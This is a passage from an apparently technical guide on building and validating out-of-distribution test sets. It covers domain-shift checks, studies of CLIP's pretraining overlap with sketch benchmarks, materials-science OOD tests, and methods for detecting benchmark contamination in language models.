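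The steps below are for a designer who has labelled data from both domains. Their order matters because each comparison depends on the earlier ones being complete.

1. State exactly what X and Y are, which shift the test set should contain, and why the other factors should stay fixed. X should list every column or channel that models may use. For coloured digits, this decides whether a changed link between colour and digit counts as a covariate shift or a conditional one. Variables that probably affect both X and Y but are missing belong in the statement too.

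2. Compare the label frequencies, and use resampling or weighting to make a version of the test set in which they match the training data. If the intended shift is a covariate shift that naturally changes how common the labels are, keep the original as the main test set. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much the label frequencies matter.

3. Check overlap with a domain classifier that sees only X. Report its accuracy on held-out examples and the share of examples with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after correcting for unequal sample sizes. If there is almost no overlap, repeat the check on a summary that contains everything relevant to the label, such as the shape of a digit without its colour.

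4. Measure the conditional change on the common support, with DISDE for one model's accuracy or the CJSD for the data alone. Run the same measurement on two random halves of the training domain to see how large a value chance and estimation error can produce. If the change is large, use a method like Liu and colleagues' to find the inputs it affects, and look for a missing variable, as Cai and colleagues suggest.

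5. Audit the labels by mixing examples from both domains and giving them to the same annotators, without saying where each came from. Include examples from regions with a large conditional change and examples that accurate models get wrong. Where the label is a recorded event, such as a return to hospital, check instead that both domains define and extract it in the same way. If the audit changes any labels, repeat steps 2 to 4.

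6. Report what nobody could compare. In the earlier example with 30% photographs and 70% sketches, the designer should publish the difference of 0.02 on the photographs with the 30% beside it, and state any reason for believing that the labelling of the sketches didn't change, such as shared annotation instructions.

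## Checking that test data lies outside the training data

The steps above compare a test set with the labelled training data, but most image and language models learn from other data first. In pretraining, a network learns general features from a large collection of images or text. Finetuning then adapts it to the labelled examples of one task. A test domain that is absent from the labelled examples may be common in the pretraining data, so the same test set can be out-of-distribution for one model but not for another.

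Ye and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared training methods. They started their image networks from one pretrained on ImageNet, except the network for NICO, whose animals and vehicles mostly belong to classes also in ImageNet. They mention only this overlap of classes and did not count shared images. PACS raises a similar concern, but they kept the pretraining there. When photographs are the held-out domain, their style is not new to a network pretrained on about a million ImageNet photographs. The diversity shift of 0.81 for PACS does not reflect this, because it compares the test domain only with the other PACS domains.

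### Removing images that resemble the test set

CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, is far more accurate than ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions. Both sets were designed to contain images unlike those in ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which include many drawings.

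In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, an open dataset used to train versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was more accurate on sketches with closer neighbours in LAION-400M. Its accuracy was 35% on sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

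This correlation does not show that the neighbours caused the accuracy, since common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the neighbours and retrained the model:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
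3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

After step 3, each test image is as far from its nearest neighbour in the web data as from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet.

| Training data | Images removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
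| Neighbours of ImageNet-Sketch removed | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Neighbours of ImageNet-R removed | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Neighbours of six test sets removed | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scored about 36 points higher, and removing the close neighbours reduced that lead by only 5 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns more general features because its data is large and diverse.

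### Removing a whole domain

They had not tried to remove every sketch from LAION. That would have required a nearly perfect domain classifier and a decision about borderline cases, such as tattoos. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture, which photographs preserve in fine detail and renditions simplify or flatten.

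They trained classifiers on part of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class really belonged to it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The strict thresholds discard more than half of the photographs, but that matters less than letting drawings into LAION-Natural.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong domain.

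| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training on photographs alone more than halved accuracy on renditions compared with training on the random sample, but did not reduce accuracy on photographs, so the filtered data were not worse overall. On most rendition test sets, the photograph-trained model's accuracy stayed around 0.4 times the other model's for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger ones.

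Even 17.8% may overstate how well CLIP handles a style it has never seen, because LAION-Natural probably contains some drawings. On a separate set of labelled images, only 95% of those the classifier accepted as photographs were photographs. At that rate, nearly 3 million images in LAION-Natural would not be photographs.

### Why the two experiments lead to different conclusions

If a test image is a sketch of a dog, removing its close neighbours from the training data deletes other sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and cars. A model can still learn from these how lines represent objects, and learn from photographs what dogs look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their domain classifier to the dataset pruned against all six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of its images, around 11 million, were still renditions. The strict classifier had found about 16 million before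 pruning.

The accuracies in the two experiments are compatible because CLIP does not need near-copies of the test sketches, but it does need many drawings of some kind. The later experiment undermines the earlier explanation that scale and diversity had taught CLIP to handle styles outside its training data. Removing near-duplicates is enough to test whether a model recognises new sketches, but testing whether it generalises to a new style requires the whole style to be outside the training support.

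### Held-out materials inside the training region

Even without pretraining, a test set can fail to lie outside the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 tests from three materials databases. Each test held out all materials with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain crystal symmetry. The models trained on the rest and mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

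Most of these tests were easy. In one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN explained over 95% of the variance in formation energy for 85% of the held-out elements. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68% of them. Predictions failed mainly for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

Li and colleagues compressed each material's features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. They estimated the density of the training data on this map and counted a test material as inside the training region if the density at its position was above 0.001.

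| Held-out materials | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Containing an element from row 5 of the periodic table | 93% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

Within a single test, predictions were also better for materials inside the training region than for those outside it. In the oxygen test, R² was above 0.9 for the few materials inside the region and close to 0 for those outside.

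Li and colleagues found that the error on materials with five or more elements fell steadily with more training data and was lower than on ordinary held-out data, as one would expect if the model was interpolating. Other researchers had instead presented success on these materials as an ability that emerges in large models. Outside the training region, more data helped little or made predictions worse. When Li and colleagues increased a training set with no hydrogen compounds from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold.

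Whether an element is new also depends on how the model represents it. Most of the models described elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place magnesium close to elements in the training data. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads element names as text, has no such information built in. It performed worst in most tests with a held-out element, although its accuracy was good on ordinary test data.

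The density check also has weaknesses. A two-dimensional map discards information, and the result depends on the chosen threshold of 0.001. A network trained without any compounds of an element may place those compounds among familiar ones because it has not learned to distinguish them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density does not track error perfectly for individual materials, although average error tends to fall as density rises. The method is therefore better at showing that a test set mostly requires interpolation than at classifying a single material.

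### What nearest-neighbour similarity can establish

An analyst with access to the training data can search it for the items most similar to each test item. A match is strong evidence of exposure because a person can inspect the pair. Finding no match is weaker evidence that there was no exposure, because the search depends on the chosen features and can miss a shared style, as with the sketches.

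Similarity may also predict accuracy poorly. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) finetuned CLIP-type models on five domain generalization benchmarks, including PACS. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted whether the finetuned model classified the image correctly. Alignment, the similarity between the pretrained model's vectors for the image and for its correct label, was a better predictor.

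They used alignment to split the test images into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" groups. CLIPood, the best single method overall, scored 84.7% on the first group and 57.1% on the second. The group names are too strong, because alignment measures what the model learned, not what its training data contained. Some of the poorly aligned images are also simply harder, since even models trained on the test domains fell from 91.0% on the first group to 75.8% on the second.

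For text, the usual search looks for shared strings of words or characters, so it misses reworded test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but show how to solve it. They compared vectors for the test items with vectors for all of the finetuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, then had language models judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

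Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data, but false positives would raise the figures. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of them would flag 63% of problems that had no duplicate. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, but the CodeForces figure still depends heavily on that model's accuracy. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

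Training on duplicates of some test items can also raise accuracy on test items that have no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates (rewritten versions) of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Finetuning on similar texts that were not duplicates had almost no effect. As with CLIP and drawings, examples of the right kind helped even when the test item itself was missing from the training data, so deleting copies of test items doesn't make a benchmark out-of-distribution. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, however, semantic duplicates barely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

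### What domain labels can establish

Labelling the whole training corpus by domain addresses whether the model has seen this kind of data at all, which a similarity search leaves open. It requires access to the corpus and a domain that people can define. Drawings are a reasonably well-defined domain, but ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because they fooled earlier models, and nobody can say which other photographs belong to the same domain.

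Even a classifier that missed only 1% of 16 million renditions would leave 160,000 in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that adding relatively few renditions to a large set of photographs was enough for good accuracy on renditions, so a designer should report the estimated number that remain as well as the classifier's accuracy. The materials study also suggests that a correct label such as "contains magnesium" may not mark a difference that affects the model's performance.

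### What collection dates can establish

A test item written after a model's training data was collected cannot have been copied into that data. Comparing dates requires no access to the corpus, so this check is useful for language models whose developers don't disclose their data. But it establishes only that the item is new. A new sketch is the same kind of image as older sketches, which the training data may include, and a new question may rely on old facts. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses the term "derivative" for cases in which the benchmark never leaked but its source material was in the training data.

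Date limits can also leave very few test items. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models on competition problems from before and after their cutoff dates. All three did better on the earlier problems, but only 29 problems, 20% of the dataset, were recent enough for every model. *Dated Data* (2024) shows that a model's knowledge of a source often ends at a different date than the developer's reported cutoff, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages.

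A fall in accuracy after the cutoff may mean that earlier items leaked, as many researchers assume, or just that later items are harder. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the lack of a fall is no more conclusive. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average. But when the researchers blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points. For three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier benchmark, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

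The comparison therefore shows whether exposure raised scores on a particular kind of question, but not whether exposure occurred. The same limit applies to *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark. The accuracy of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not change suddenly between release years. This is evidence against a leak concentrated in one period, but not against exposure spread over many years.

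### When the training data is undisclosed

Without the training corpus, an analyst can only look for signs of the test data in the model's behaviour. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a score, CoDeC, based on how a model's confidence changes when its prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. The added examples usually make a model more confident on new data, but can make it less confident on data it has memorised. Across six models, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower for benchmark years after the training cutoff, as expected if the score detects memorisation.

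Recitation of test items is more direct evidence that a model was trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which are language models that have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced its full question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

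The researchers also recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. The recalculated score penalizes leakage and doesn't estimate how well the model would do on new questions. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. On OpenBookQA, it answered 99% and 97% correctly. Either the leak raised these scores by only a few points, or the model had also learned the remaining items without reproducing them.

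The second possibility is realistic because exact matching misses many leaked items. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval with more tests, yet the method counted only 6% of it as leaked for ERNIE, probably because many of the reference solutions differ. The method would also miss paraphrased items, so a low count, such as DeepSeek's, can't prove that a test set was absent from training.

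Developers with full access to the training data can miss contamination too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the model's training data contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The developers had tracked the model's GPQA score throughout the affected stage of training. It rose gradually from 32% to 43%, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced, and some other benchmark scores rose at least as much. Outsiders found the questions shortly after release by reading the dataset, which they could do only because it was public.
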